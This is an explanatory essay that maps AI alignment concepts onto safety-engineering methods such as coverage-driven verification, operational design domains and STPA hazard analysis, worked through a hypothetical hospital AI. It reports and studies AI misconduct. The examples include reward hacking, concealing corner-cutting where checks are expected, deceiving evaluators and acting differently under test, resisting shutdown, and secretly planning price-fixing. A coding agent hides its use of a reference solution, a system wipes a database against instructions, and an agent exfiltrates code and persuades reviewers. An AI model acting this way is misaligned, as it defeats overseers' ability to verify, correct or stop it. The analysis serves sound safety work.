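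Foretellix's *Coverage driven alignment* proposes six dimensions for testing AI models, including the type of temptation, the model's role and the severity of the situation. If each had five values, there would be 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. Crossing only two dimensions at a time gives 15 pairs with 25 buckets of combined values each, for a much more manageable total of 375. In one illustrative bucket, an AI chief executive tempted by profit fails 0.5 percent of the time, but that low rate is weak evidence because testers have done only 23 percent of the planned runs.

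When rare combinations are tested heavily, the overall score no longer describes ordinary use. With 50 cases in each cell, the learned rule fails half the time, compared with 2 percent of the time in the original mix. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of an image classifier that recognizes 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 percent accuracy, and one with the opposite mix measures 86 percent. At Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, accuracy is 90.7 percent. Wiesbrock therefore wants test cases to match the frequencies of real use. The hospital can test every cell thoroughly and still get a realistic overall score by weighting each cell's failure rate by how often such patients arrive.

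Repair also differs from ordinary debugging. Wiesbrock notes that nobody can locate the place in the code where a neural network made an error. Foretellix recommends varying the failing cases to see how far the problem extends, training on that whole range of cases rather than on the few failures, and testing again.

CDV found the fault here because somebody had listed severity and the presence of a doctor as separate dimensions. If the system had instead learned to be careful during the day shift, a table of severity against doctors might not show a clear pattern. Random variation makes tests more likely to hit such a case, but somebody still has to notice what the failures have in common.

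### From motivated reasoning to strategic deception

In *motivated reasoning*, the system prescribes a treatment that is too expensive because the reward favors expensive treatments, and it writes a medically reasonable rationale. Foretellix compares this to doctors who deceive themselves into believing that the more lucrative treatment is justified. An engineer would call the bias in the reward a bug, whatever the system "believes". Reading the rationales probably won't expose the bias, since each one is plausible by itself. A better test would compare prescriptions for pairs of patients who differ only in how much their treatment earns.

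*Knowing reward-satisfaction* is more blatant. The system has written principles that forbid cutting corners and normally obeys them, but it openly cuts corners when the reward is high enough. This violates an existing requirement, so verification can find the bug if the tests include strong incentives to cut corners. The repair may still involve the specification, because the reward conflicts with the written principles.

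In *partial hiding*, the system cuts corners but conceals this only where it expects someone to check. Foretellix still counts this among the bug-like failures. Testers can look for unconcealed corner-cutting by trying many situations that the system had no reason to prepare for. This method fails if the system behaves well whenever it classifies a situation as a test.

Foretellix places one case, *strategic deception*, outside the overlap between bugs and misalignment. Here the system has an unintended objective that persists across tasks. It distinguishes testing from real use and manages the evidence its evaluators see, or even corrupts their tools. An engineer who finds and fixes failures through testing can no longer assume that fewer failures mean a better system. Foretellix suggests examining earlier versions of the model for half-formed signs of concealment, and also relying on monitoring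 and containment.

Foretellix tentatively compares these cases with Anthropic's system card, a public report on testing, for its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The card has no clear example of either of the two simplest cases, perhaps because developers already filter them out, but the intermediate ones are prominent. In a business simulation, the model refused in writing to join a price-fixing scheme while privately planning to match the cartel's prices. In another case, a coding agent found a finished reference solution in the project's history, used it, and did not mention it in its report to the user. Anthropic's automated monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. This is one developer's account of its own models, but it suggests that the failures now worth testing for are often not innocent.

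Some bugs are not misalignments. If the hospital system misses a rare disease that was absent from its training, Foretellix calls this an implementation bug and a lack of ability. DeepMind makes a similar distinction by asking whether the harm comes from the model and its training or from outside facts the model never received. If an AI system jokes about death without having been told that the user is at a funeral, DeepMind calls this a mistake.

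### Operational design domains

Coverage has to be measured against a defined set of conditions. For automated vehicles, engineers write down the conditions under which a system is designed to work, called its *operational design domain* (ODD). An ODD might include highways in clear weather and exclude city streets and snow. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, argues that every use of AI would benefit from an ODD, partly because engineers can then build detectors that signal when a system has left it.

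An ODD helps to sort failures of generalization. If the hospital declared that its system works only with a doctor present, using it without one is misuse. If the declared domain includes wards without doctors, the testers missed part of it. But when a system has learned a proxy, the condition that matters is often one nobody thought to declare.

Hollander adds that testing must cover conditions both inside and outside the domain, because a car with a no-snow ODD must still do something sensible when it starts to snow. The car must also be verified again for each new domain, for example when a manufacturer takes it from a country that drives on the right to one that drives on the left.

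The idea is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because its users can ask it for almost anything. Khlaaf considers evaluating such a model's safety intractable without a defined domain, and compares this to certifying a "generic" vehicle, which aviation regulators do not do. Khlaaf would instead carry out a risk assessment for each intended use, recording the application, the people involved, the interfaces, the protected groups and the assets at stake. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) similarly has experts in a field declare which behaviors are acceptable in a given setting, while the evaluation procedure stays the same across fields.

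This works better for the hospital than for the AI lab, which releases one model for uses that nobody has listed. Foretellix has the same problem in its example of an AI chief executive, because restaurants and vending machines call for different tests and each business strategy adds more dimensions. Foretellix proposes testing a general model first and then each kind of business separately, but concedes that this may be too hard. Wiesbrock's method also requires knowing how often each situation occurs, and for a general-purpose model that can change whenever users find a new use for it.

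*The Alignment Trap* (2025) draws a much stronger conclusion. It argues that verification needs a complete specification, and that none can exist for a requirement like "don't manipulate humans". But Hollander says that initial requirements are always partial and verification is never finished, so engineers try to reduce risk as much as they can with the time and money available. Großmann reviews mathematical proofs that verifying AI systems can be extremely hard, and notes that they concern the worst case and do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify. The paper's argument is therefore much stronger against a general guarantee of alignment than against testing a hospital system for a stated use.

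### The optimizer finds the gap

The engineering terms leave out the search process behind reward hacking. Training tries many behaviors and reinforces the ones that score well, so it tends to find any gap in the specification where bad behavior earns a high score. A valve with a flawed specification involves no such search. *AI Deception* (2025) describes reward hacking as the result of a powerful optimizer exploiting a misspecified proxy.

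Suppose one behavior in 10,000 exploits a gap in the specification. In a passive component, the exploit might occur once in 10,000 uses, which could be tolerable. Training that samples a million behaviors will sample the exploit about 100 times, and each time the higher reward makes it more likely. By the end, the exploit may be what the system normally does. An estimate of how rare the behavior was before training is therefore a poor guide to how common it will be afterwards.

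Großmann cites two studies that support this concern. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that optimizing a proxy can reduce the true reward unless strong conditions hold. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that stronger optimization first improved performance on a more trusted measure and then reduced it. An unchanged specification can therefore seem adequate in early tests and fail later.

Engineers have experience with people who exploit rules, such as call-center staff who hang up on difficult customers, but they don't usually have to expect this from a component. CDV offers some protection because constantly testing new cases makes it harder for a model to settle on a shortcut. Hollander expects that repeated penalties for bad shortcuts will often generalize correctly. But Foretellix acknowledges that the method is only as good as its checks, and a model under pressure to pass every check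 may learn to exploit whatever they miss.

### Crosswalk entries

Outer alignment is rated "the same" because validation applies to it unchanged, as long as developers repeat the validation after training has had time to expose the gaps. The other three terms are partial matches.

| Alignment term | Engineering term | Method | Verdict | What the engineering term leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
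| Reward hacking | Specification error | Validate the requirements, add what is missing, then retrain and retest | Partial match | The optimizer's search for gaps that pay |
| Goal misgeneralization | Gap in test coverage, or use outside the operational design domain | Cross the dimensions that training data left entangled | Partial match | The system stays capable while pursuing the wrong goal |
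| Outer alignment | Validation, applied to the training objective | Compare results with what people want, under realistic conditions | The same | Little |
| Inner alignment | Verification, applied to the trained model | Test behavior against the stated objective | Partial match | The learned goal, which can be wrong even when every test passes |

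## Translating oversight, shutdown and deception

Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization arise in training. Scalable oversight, corrigibility, deceptive alignment and loss of control concern what happens when people try to supervise the trained system. To translate these four terms, an engineer moves up one level in the control structure, to the loop in which people control the hospital's AI system.

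Suppose the hospital appoints a safety officer for the AI system. The officer's control actions include changing the system's instructions, replacing its model and taking it offline. Feedback comes from spot checks, ward records and the system's own reports. The officer's process model includes beliefs about how capable the system is and what goal it pursues. An *actuator*, like the valve on a boiler, puts the officer's commands into effect, and a *sensor*, like a thermometer, collects feedback.

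Scalable oversight concerns the feedback in this loop, corrigibility concerns whether commands take effect, and deceptive alignment concerns the process model. In gradual loss of control, the whole loop weakens.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

John Thomas, Leveson's co-author on the handbook, lists four types of hazardous control action in a set of training slides, Thomas (2013). Here they are for the command to take the hospital system offline:

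| How the command becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Withheld when needed | The system is missing strokes, and the officer leaves it running |
| Given when harmful | The officer switches it off on a night when nothing else is watching 40 patients |
| Mistimed | The officer switches it off before the extra nurses arrive, or hours after the first missed stroke |
| Held for the wrong duration | The officer restarts it before anyone has found the fault, or leaves it off long after the repair |

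Discussions of AI shutdown often treat stopping as the safe choice, but the second row shows that it can also cause harm.

Thomas (2018) describes a mistimed action in which the software worked as designed. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway in a crosswind. The software's conditions for braking included 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing gear leg and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. But the plane touched down on one side first, and its wheels skimmed over the water. The wheel brakes stayed off for four seconds and the reverse thrusters for nine, by which time the plane was 1,525 meters down a 2,800-meter runway. Two people died. Airbus later lowered the weight threshold to 2 tons. The software's process model still had the plane in the air after it had landed, which is the opposite of the Mars Polar Lander's error.

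According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* by Steve Barrett and colleagues, timing and duration may be especially difficult for people who supervise AI because an AI system can act much faster than they can. If the hospital system handles two cases a minute and the officer needs 15 minutes to notice a fault and respond, 30 more patients will pass through the system in that time.

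In all four types, the controller makes the wrong choice. The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas adds that a safe command can also lead to a loss if the controlled process carries it out badly or not at all.

### Barrett and colleagues' table of causes

Barrett and colleagues have done part of the translation in a table that links characteristics of AI to failures in a control loop. They started from a simple loop with human controllers, an actuator, a sensor and a controlled process that contains an AI system already in operation. For each part, they asked how an advanced AI system could cause control to fail. For example, managers might depend on the system too heavily to switch it off, or overestimate its abilities and give it work it cannot do.

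They then classified these scenarios using STPA's categories, such as the control action involved and the way it became unsafe. A final column lists the characteristics of AI behind each scenario. Engineers protecting a particular system can read a row from hazard to cause. Regulators may prefer to start from a characteristic such as deception and see what it could lead to.

One row runs as follows:

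1. The hazard is that the system does not meet a safety constraint.
2. The control action is the kill switch, or the decision to let the system continue operating.
3. People withhold this action or apply it for the wrong duration.
4. They do so because their process model is wrong.
5. The AI system's goals differ from those its designers intended and its controllers assume. It complies with commands only when they support its own goals or do not interfere with them.
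6. The underlying characteristics are "outer misalignment", "agency" and "situational awareness".

In the hospital, the constraint might be that a doctor must know the condition of every severely ill patient. The system's developers rewarded it for closing cases, and it learned to pursue that goal, which is outer misalignment. The officer leaves it running, mistakenly believing that its goal is to get patients treated. The system has agency because it acts without waiting for instructions. Its situational awareness includes awareness of the officer's supervision, so its behavior can depend on that supervision.

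This row combines two faults. The officer doesn't use the switch because of a false belief, and the system might not stop even if the officer used it. Elsewhere in the paper, Barrett and colleagues classify a nearly identical scenario as a command that the controlled process fails to carry out. Better feedback could correct the officer's belief but would not make the switch work, so an analyst who uses the row should split it in two. The term "outer misalignment" is also too narrow, since a system that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward could behave the same way.

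The authors call the table preliminary and leave open whether it would apply to AI more capable than people. It does not cover training or groups of interacting AI systems.

### Scalable oversight as a feedback problem

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that a model can become more expert than its supervisors. If that happens, the safety officer could read every treatment plan the system writes and still not know whether the plans are good.

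An engineer would call this *inadequate feedback*. It appears in Thomas (2017), a diagram of the causes of unsafe control actions, alongside delayed feedback and inaccurate measurements. In an example from Thomas (2020), a pilot commanded the aircraft's nose up at low airspeed, believing that the automatic throttle would increase thrust. The throttle was in a "hold" mode, and the pilot lacked adequate feedback to tell whether it would leave that mode.

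The usual remedy is a better sensor. A second AI system that reviews the first one's treatment plans is a new sensor. Engineers can check a thermometer in ice water because they know the water's temperature, but nobody knows the right answer for a plan that no doctor can judge. The hospital could test the reviewer on old cases with known outcomes. That would help, though the reviewer might still do worse on harder or less familiar cases.

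Developers also use feedback to train the system, so poor feedback does more damage than it would in a heating system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a possible vicious circle. As people check an AI agent less carefully, they approve more bad work. If developers treat those approvals as success, training can favor confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which further discourage careful checking.

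Suppose 10 of every 100 treatment plans are wrong. A careful doctor catches 8 of these and approves the other 92 plans, 2 of which are wrong. A hurried doctor catches only 3 and approves 97 plans, of which 7 are wrong. A developer who looked only at the rise in approvals from 92 to 97 percent would think the system had improved, although the plans are no better and more than three times as many errors reach patients.

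The match between scalable oversight and inadequate feedback is an inference from the structure of the control loop. Barrett and colleagues come close to making it when they list AI's inscrutability among sensor problems and the knowledge gap between people and AI among controller problems.

### Corrigibility and commands that take effect

Corrigibility concerns the other half of the loop, where the controller issues a command and the system has to carry it out. The corresponding category in Barrett and colleagues' table is "control action not executed". Applying it to corrigibility is again an inference, but a small one, since their examples include an AI system that resists shutdown.

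Industrial engineers usually design a stop that doesn't depend on how the machine behaves. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) gives the examples of emergency-stop buttons and the rods that shut down a nuclear reactor. The ability to halt a process then lies in its surroundings, as when an emergency stop cuts the power to a saw. Corrigibility, by contrast, is a disposition of the AI system itself.

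Several mathematical results suggest that this disposition is hard to build in. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, cites theorems by Thornley showing that agents meeting modest-looking conditions often try to get their shutdown button pressed or to keep it from being pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off. It also cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no ordinary scale of rewards can express the rule that disobeying a shutdown command is never permissible.

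A large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty. Suppose the hospital system earns 1 point for each case it closes and loses 10,000 points for ignoring a stop command. If it could close 10,001 more cases by staying on, ignoring the command would give it the higher total. A larger penalty only increases the number of cases needed. To prevent this, the designer would have to rank obeying the stop command above every other objective, so that no number of points could outweigh it.

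*The Law of Stop* concludes that a stop cannot be assured from inside the agent and that regulators should rely on permissions and external layers. This conclusion is stronger than the paper's evidence supports, because the paper cites work showing that designers can make some learning algorithms "safely interruptible". Ranking the stop command first would also be a solution inside the agent. But the practical advice is sound, because a designer who isn't sure that a system will obey should want a stop that works even if it doesn't.

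An external stop also has to reach everything the system has started. *Position* (2026), a paper on controllable AI, says an interruption must prevent the system from continuing by other means, such as tool calls or delegation. If the hospital system has passed part of its work to another program, switching off one server leaves that part running.

Corrigibility covers more than stopping. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, who also wanted agents that do not deceive people and that preserve and repair safety measures such as the shutdown button. Some safety equipment helps with its own upkeep in modest ways, such as a smoke alarm that chirps when its battery runs low. But engineers normally assign upkeep to people, and the phrase "the command takes effect" does not cover it.

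Obeying a command can also be unsafe. Barrett and colleagues imagine an AI agent that monitors chat groups for bomb threats. Its controllers order it to flag every conversation containing a certain term. The agent does not comply, because it has learned that the term would produce more false alarms than the human analysts can handle. The controllers notice and force the change through, which makes the analysts more likely to miss a real threat. In STPA's terms, the command is harmful to give, and a perfectly corrigible system would carry it out.

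*Revisiting the shutdown problem* deals with this partly by requiring shutdown only in specified circumstances, since the desirable behavior may vary with the circumstances. This fits engineering practice, but people have to choose the circumstances in advance. If the system could decide when they apply, its obedience would again depend on its judgment.

### Deceptive alignment as a false process model

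Barrett and colleagues themselves match deceptive alignment to a false process model. In their scenario, the controller believes that testing has verified a system's alignment, but the system is deceptively aligned. The controller's process model is therefore false, and the decision to deploy the system based on that model is an unsafe control action.

Engineers are familiar with false process models. At the Moerdijk chemical plant, operators relied on an outdated belief about catalyst pellets whose composition had changed. Barrett and colleagues list similar errors about AI, such as underestimating a system's abilities or not noticing that its operating conditions no longer resemble those it was trained in. The usual remedy is to gather more evidence and update the process model.

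Passing more tests of the same kind may not make deceptive alignment less likely. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the hospital system has a serious fault. A sound system would pass every test, and an ordinary faulty one would have a 10 percent chance of failing each test. After 50 passes, the chance of an ordinary fault is less than 1 in 1,700. But if the possible fault is a hidden goal, and a system with that goal always behaves well in tests, the chance is still 1 in 10, because sound and deceptive systems pass equally often. A tester who wrongly treats the fault as ordinary will become much more confident in the system than the results justify.

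Feedback that does not come through the system would be better. In the bomb-threat example, the controllers compare the agent's flags with threat information from other sources. The hospital could compare the system's reports with laboratory results and patients' later outcomes. Such checks are good practice even for ordinary faults, but they are essential when the system may be deceptive.

Engineers have some experience with controlled processes that deceive their controllers, because many of those processes include people. For example, a department may send an executive misleading reports. Barrett and colleagues see this as one reason to think STPA suits AI, though they warn that AI may differ from people in its speed and in the scale at which it could deceive. The term "false process model" accurately describes the controller's error, but it covers both an error caused by a changed catalyst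 and one that a system produces in pursuit of a goal.

### Gradual loss of control as drift

According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), early writing on AI safety mostly treated loss of control as a threshold that a sufficiently capable system either crosses or does not. Later work added slower, chronic forms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both cases in which people passively cede control and cases in which AI systems actively undermine it.

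Engineers call the passive form drift toward higher risk. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on Leveson, describe how an organization that has had no accidents becomes complacent and its understanding of the controlled process goes out of date. Weaknesses build up until an event exposes several at once. Investigators may then focus on that event and miss the years of decline before it.

Doctors in the hospital might review every case at first, then one in five, then one in fifty, and managers might cut a night shift. Each change looks reasonable because nothing has gone wrong yet. But if the chance of a serious accident is 10 percent a year, there is a 59 percent chance of going five years without one (0.9⁵), so an accident-free record is weak evidence that the old precautions were unnecessary. By then the hospital may also depend so much on the system that managers will not switch it off even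 when they know they should.

Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a formal safety review of each change. Either an audit's findings or the lack of an audit can be a warning sign.

The match is good for a single hospital but weaker for a whole society, because audits depend on someone outside the declining loop still being able to find and correct the problem. If regulators, courts and auditors also come to depend on AI, their control may weaken at the same time. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, add that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. One of their examples is a court that can no longer do its job because it is swamped with AI-generated fake evidence.

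### Is loss of control a harm or a hazard?

Some definitions of loss of control are broader than others. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for AI developers, refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts only cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this narrower definition to reserve a special emergency response for catastrophes.

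*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) mentions a real incident in which a coding system wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions not to change anything. It argues that this would count as loss of control under the European definition but not under the International AI Safety Report's wording at the time, which required "no clear path to regaining control". The incident should also count under *The Missing Boundary* (2026), which defines loss of control as an unauthorized action with an observable effect that no safeguard interrupts. Under that definition, an attempt that a safeguard blocks is not loss of control, whatever the system intended.

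Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into three degrees rather than setting a single threshold. "Deviation" causes limited harm, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. They graph scenarios by severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). But they use the same estimate of economic damage for both, so the graph cannot distinguish a brief disaster from a lasting one of equal cost.

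These definitions leave open whether losing control is bad in itself. Barrett and colleagues attribute to Francesca Gomez the view that loss of control is a harm, like death or financial loss, that people should prevent whatever its further consequences. They say it is more commonly treated as a hazardous state that may lead to harm. Chin and colleagues' definition is closer to Gomez's view. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people who lose control have already lost something they value.

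In safety engineering, loss of control can be either a loss or a hazard, because the stakeholders choose what counts as a loss. Patients and doctors could list "people no longer decide how the hospital treats its patients" as a loss, and the analyst would then look for hazards that lead to it. If the stakeholders care only about deaths and injuries, loss of control is a hazard, and the analyst writes a safety constraint against it. The second choice has a precedent in aviation, where Thomas lists "aircraft loss of controlled flight" as a system hazard. A pilot with enough height may recover and land safely.

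In the hospital system, loss of control is better classed as a hazard by default, because people can often regain control before anyone gets hurt. The case for calling it a loss is much stronger when control is gone for good, since people could then never correct the system's mistakes. An analyst should state the choice at the start, because someone who lists only deaths and injuries as losses may overlook a system that keeps every patient healthy but can't be overruled.

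Stix and colleagues found that the meaning of the phrase also varies between industries and even within them. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. An engineer who hears it from an AI researcher should ask who has lost control of what, and whether they can regain it.

### Crosswalk entries

All five entries are partial matches. The last column shows which of them a source makes and which are inferences.

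| Alignment term | Engineering term | Method | Verdict | What the engineering term leaves out | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Inadequate feedback | Add independent sources of feedback, and test reviewers on cases with known outcomes | Partial match | Nobody may know the right answer, and training can make the feedback worse | Inference from the control loop |
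| Corrigibility | Execution of control actions | Provide a stop that needs no cooperation from the system, and test it | Partial match | The system's own disposition, including whether it preserves safety measures | Inference from a category in Barrett and colleagues' table |
| Deceptive alignment | False process model | Check beliefs about the system against evidence that does not come through it | Partial match | The system produces the false belief in pursuit of a goal | Barrett and colleagues |
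| Loss of control | Hazard, or a loss if stakeholders list it as one | Write a safety constraint against it, or trace the hazards that lead to it | Partial match | Control may be impossible to regain | Barrett and colleagues report both views; the default is an inference |
| Gradual loss of control | Drift toward higher risk | Audit regularly, and review the safety of each change | Partial match | The auditors and regulators may be losing control too | Barrett and colleagues, for single systems; the extension to society is an inference |

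## Carrying out a hazard analysis on a system that contains AI

The crosswalk tables list a method beside each term, but an engineer who wants to find out which problems a particular hospital has needs a procedure that works through the whole system. STPA, the hazard-analysis method built on STAMP, does this in four steps. The analyst defines the losses, hazards and constraints, draws the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions, and explains how each could occur. The analyst labels each result to link it to earlier ones, so a team that later wants to drop a requirement can see which loss it guards against.

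### Losses, hazards and constraints

The analyst first has to decide whose losses count. Hospital managers might add lawsuits and bad publicity to the list, but suppose the stakeholders settle on two:

- L-1: A patient dies or suffers lasting harm from a treatable illness.
- L-2: Patients' medical records reach people who have no right to see them.

Writing a cause into the definition of a loss excludes the same loss when it has other causes. For example, "a patient dies because of an AI error" would leave out a patient who dies because a pager was not working.

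Next comes the system boundary. Leveson and Thomas advise including whatever the designers have some control over. If the boundary contained only the software, a call that no doctor answers would fall outside the analysis. Here the system therefore includes the software, the ward staff, the doctors on call and the paging equipment. It has four hazards:

- H-1: A severely ill patient is in the system's care and no doctor knows how ill the patient is. [L-1]
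- H-2: More patients need an urgent visit than the doctors can reach in time. [L-1]
- H-3: Staff cannot overrule or stop the AI system. [L-1]
- H-4: People outside the care team can open patients' records. [L-2]

H-3 treats loss of control as a hazard rather than a loss.

Leveson and Thomas warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because a statement like "The patient is in an unsafe condition" gives nobody anything to check. They also suggest stopping at about seven to ten hazards, because reviewers can't spot what is missing from a very long list. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used a language model to analyze a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, and ended up with 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. The breadth was deliberate, and it turned up hazards they say they would not have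 thought of, such as sending hikers into ecologically sensitive areas. But another entry was that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard", which is a missing remedy rather than a hazard.

The analyst then turns each hazard into constraints. For H-2, the number of patients who need an urgent visit must stay within what the doctors can handle, and if too many are waiting, staff must find out and bring in more doctors.

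### The control structure

The control structure is a diagram with hospital managers at the top, then doctors, then the AI system, and patient care at the bottom. Downward arrows are commands and upward arrows are feedback. The arrows represent the content of messages, so "call a doctor" is a better label than "pager signal".

It can be hard to decide which way an arrow points. A doctor can overrule the AI system, so a call from the system to the doctor looks like feedback. But if hospital rules oblige the doctor to come, the system is directing the doctor's time. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) considers the same question for a system that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies. It concludes that the system constrains physicians' decisions if the hospital requires them to use the warnings. Suppose the rules here do oblige the doctor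 to come, which makes the call a control action. A wrong choice usually does little damage, because an analyst who had labeled the call as feedback would still ask later what happens when that feedback is missing or late.

A worse mistake is to assume that the command an arrow represents will be obeyed. An arrow labeled "switch off" means only that someone intends to provide an off switch. Leveson and Thomas stress that the diagram implies nothing about whether anyone or anything follows commands, so it can represent an AI system that resists shutdown as well as one that complies.

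The analyst uses a controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. The AI system is responsible for getting a doctor to severely ill patients, so it needs information about how ill each patient is, which comes from vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' notes. It also needs some acknowledgment from the doctor to show whether anyone has taken the case. If the pagers can't send one, the analyst has found a flaw before considering any accidents.

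Missing feedback can look like a faulty part. The brake pedals in a flight simulator at an Austrian university kept breaking, although the same pedals held up in the real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the small dip of the nose as a plane comes to a stop, so pilots pressed harder and longer than they needed to. In their book, Leveson and Thomas recommend adding the dip rather than buying stronger pedals.

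### When calling a doctor is unsafe

For each control action, the analyst asks when withholding it, giving it, mistiming it or holding it for the wrong duration would lead to a hazard. A complete entry names the controller, the action, what is wrong with it, the circumstances and the hazard. Here are the entries for "escalate to a doctor":

| What goes wrong | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
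| Not given | U-1: The AI system does not call a doctor when a patient in its care is severely ill | H-1 |
| Given when harmful | U-2: The AI system calls a doctor to a stable patient when other patients need urgent visits | H-2 |
| Given with the wrong content | U-3: The AI system marks a call as routine when the patient is severely ill | H-1 |
| Too early | U-4: The AI system calls a doctor before the test that would reveal a severe illness has come back, and the doctor leaves reassured | H-1 |
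| Too late | U-5: The AI system calls a doctor more than 5 minutes after a patient's data show severe illness | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon | U-6: The AI system stops calling about a severely ill patient before any doctor has responded | H-1 |
| Continued too long | U-7: The AI system keeps calling doctors to a patient whom one is already treating, when others need urgent visits | H-2 |

The last two rows make sense if the system is designed so that a call is an alarm that repeats until someone answers. If a call is a single message, it has no duration, and the analyst would treat "call again" as a separate action.

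People often describe the AI system's belief where they should describe the circumstances, as in "the AI system does not call because it thinks the patient is well". Doing so assumes one cause before anyone has looked for others. Leveson and Thomas would keep U-1 even if the analyst expects a nurse to notice, since STPA considers the worst case and the nurse may be busy with someone else.

Reducing either U-1 or U-2 tends to increase the other, so a requirement that addresses only one can do harm. Suppose 1,000 patients pass through the system in a week and 20 are severely ill. On a cautious setting, the system calls doctors to 16 of those 20 and to 5 percent of the other 980, or 65 calls in total. On a more sensitive setting, it calls them to 19 of the 20 but also to about 30 percent of the others, or 313 calls. If the doctors can answer only 150 calls in time and can't tell which are urgent,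 they will reach about 9 of the 19. The sensitive setting does better on a test that counts only missed cases, even though about 9 severely ill patients see a doctor in time instead of 16.

### Loss scenarios and requirements

A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action could come about, or how a correct one could fail to work. The analyst goes round the control loop looking for explanations. For H-1, these might include:

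1. The AI system has the right information but makes the wrong decision. In training it learned to be careful only when a doctor is present, and tonight there isn't one.
2. The AI system has the wrong information. Nurses enter readings at the end of their shift, so it is working from figures that are six hours old.
3. The AI system makes the right call, but nobody receives it, because the rota still lists a doctor who left last month.
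4. A doctor receives the call but doesn't come at once, because the AI system's summary of the case sounds reassuring.

Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization belong under the first item. With conventional software, an engineer could read the decision rule and look for the flaw. *RL-STPA* (2026) notes that analysts have to reinterpret STPA's steps when a trained neural network makes the decisions. Instead of reading the rule, the analyst can list the wrong rules the model could plausibly have learned and test for each of them. To look for deceptive alignment, the analyst would repeat the exercise one level up, where the hospital's safety officer is the controller and the AI system supplies some of the feedback.

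The analyst also has to choose how far back to trace a cause. Leveson and Thomas say that the most common mistake is to list single factors, such as "sensor failure", without explaining how they connect. In one of their scenarios, an airliner's wheel-speed signal can briefly read zero while the anti-skid function is working, and the automatic brake controller may then register the aircraft as stopped. A list of broken parts would not include this scenario because the sensor is working. In the hospital, "old data" is only the start of a scenario. The analyst should also ask why nurses enter the readings late, and may find that the form takes ten minutes to fill in.

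Requirements come from turning the unsafe control actions around and from blocking the scenarios. The following five are specific enough to test:

| Requirement | Guards against | Test |
|---|---|---|
| R-1: The AI system must call a doctor to at least 95 percent of severely ill patients and to no more than 10 percent of others | U-1, U-2 | Replay the records of 400 severely ill patients and 4,000 others, as judged afterwards by specialists |
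| R-2: The call must go out within 5 minutes after data showing severe illness arrive | U-5 | Feed in such data while the system is handling its busiest load |
| R-3: The call must repeat until a doctor acknowledges it, and go to a second doctor after 3 minutes | U-6, scenario 3 | Switch off the first doctor's pager |
| R-4: The AI system must ask for new readings when a patient's latest ones are more than an hour old | Scenario 2 | Hold back the readings |
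| R-5: The AI system must make the same decision whether or not a doctor is present | Scenario 1 | Run each case twice and change only that detail |

With the patient numbers above, a system that barely met R-1 would make 117 calls a week, which the doctors could handle. The figures are illustrative, and in a real hospital the doctors would have to set them. Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" ("to be determined") wherever they don't yet know a number, so readers can see that it is missing. Vague wording such as "escalate promptly" would hide the fact that a number is needed.

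### Two early applications to AI

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to the sepsis warning system, to an insulin pump controlled by reinforcement learning, and to image generators that artists use to plan videos. For the sepsis system, the possible losses were injury or death of an infant, wasted time, damage to a physician's reputation and loss of patient privacy.

The system is supposed to predict sepsis before doctors suspect it. One unsafe control action they identify, which is easy to miss, is that the team preparing the data might choose variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion, such as a blood test that doctors order mainly when they suspect sepsis. The model could then score well on past records but be of little use on the ward, because its predictions would depend on doctors already suspecting sepsis. Across all three cases, the researchers also repeatedly found missing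 feedback between teams, for example between the people who built a dataset and those who later trained a model on it.

The researchers conclude that STPA gives its users a view of the whole system, a place for social causes of harm, a traceable link from each harm to whoever could prevent it, and a way to keep track of hazards as the system changes. The link to a responsible person seems the most useful, because a hospital that knows only that "the AI was biased" doesn't know whom to call. The evidence for all four benefits is thin, though. The researchers were largely describing their own experience with the method, and only four graduate students tried the guideline they wrote. The researchers also found that commands and feedback are a poor way to describe people who make decisions together.

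*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might send the company's secret code to outsiders. Mylius lists six losses and 18 hazards, then concentrates on one of each. From the resulting table, Mylius selects four unsafe control actions and works out an example loss scenario for each. In one, staff detect an attempt to steal code but delay the shutdown because a research project is urgent. In another, the agent persuades a human reviewer to approve work the reviewer would otherwise have found suspicious.

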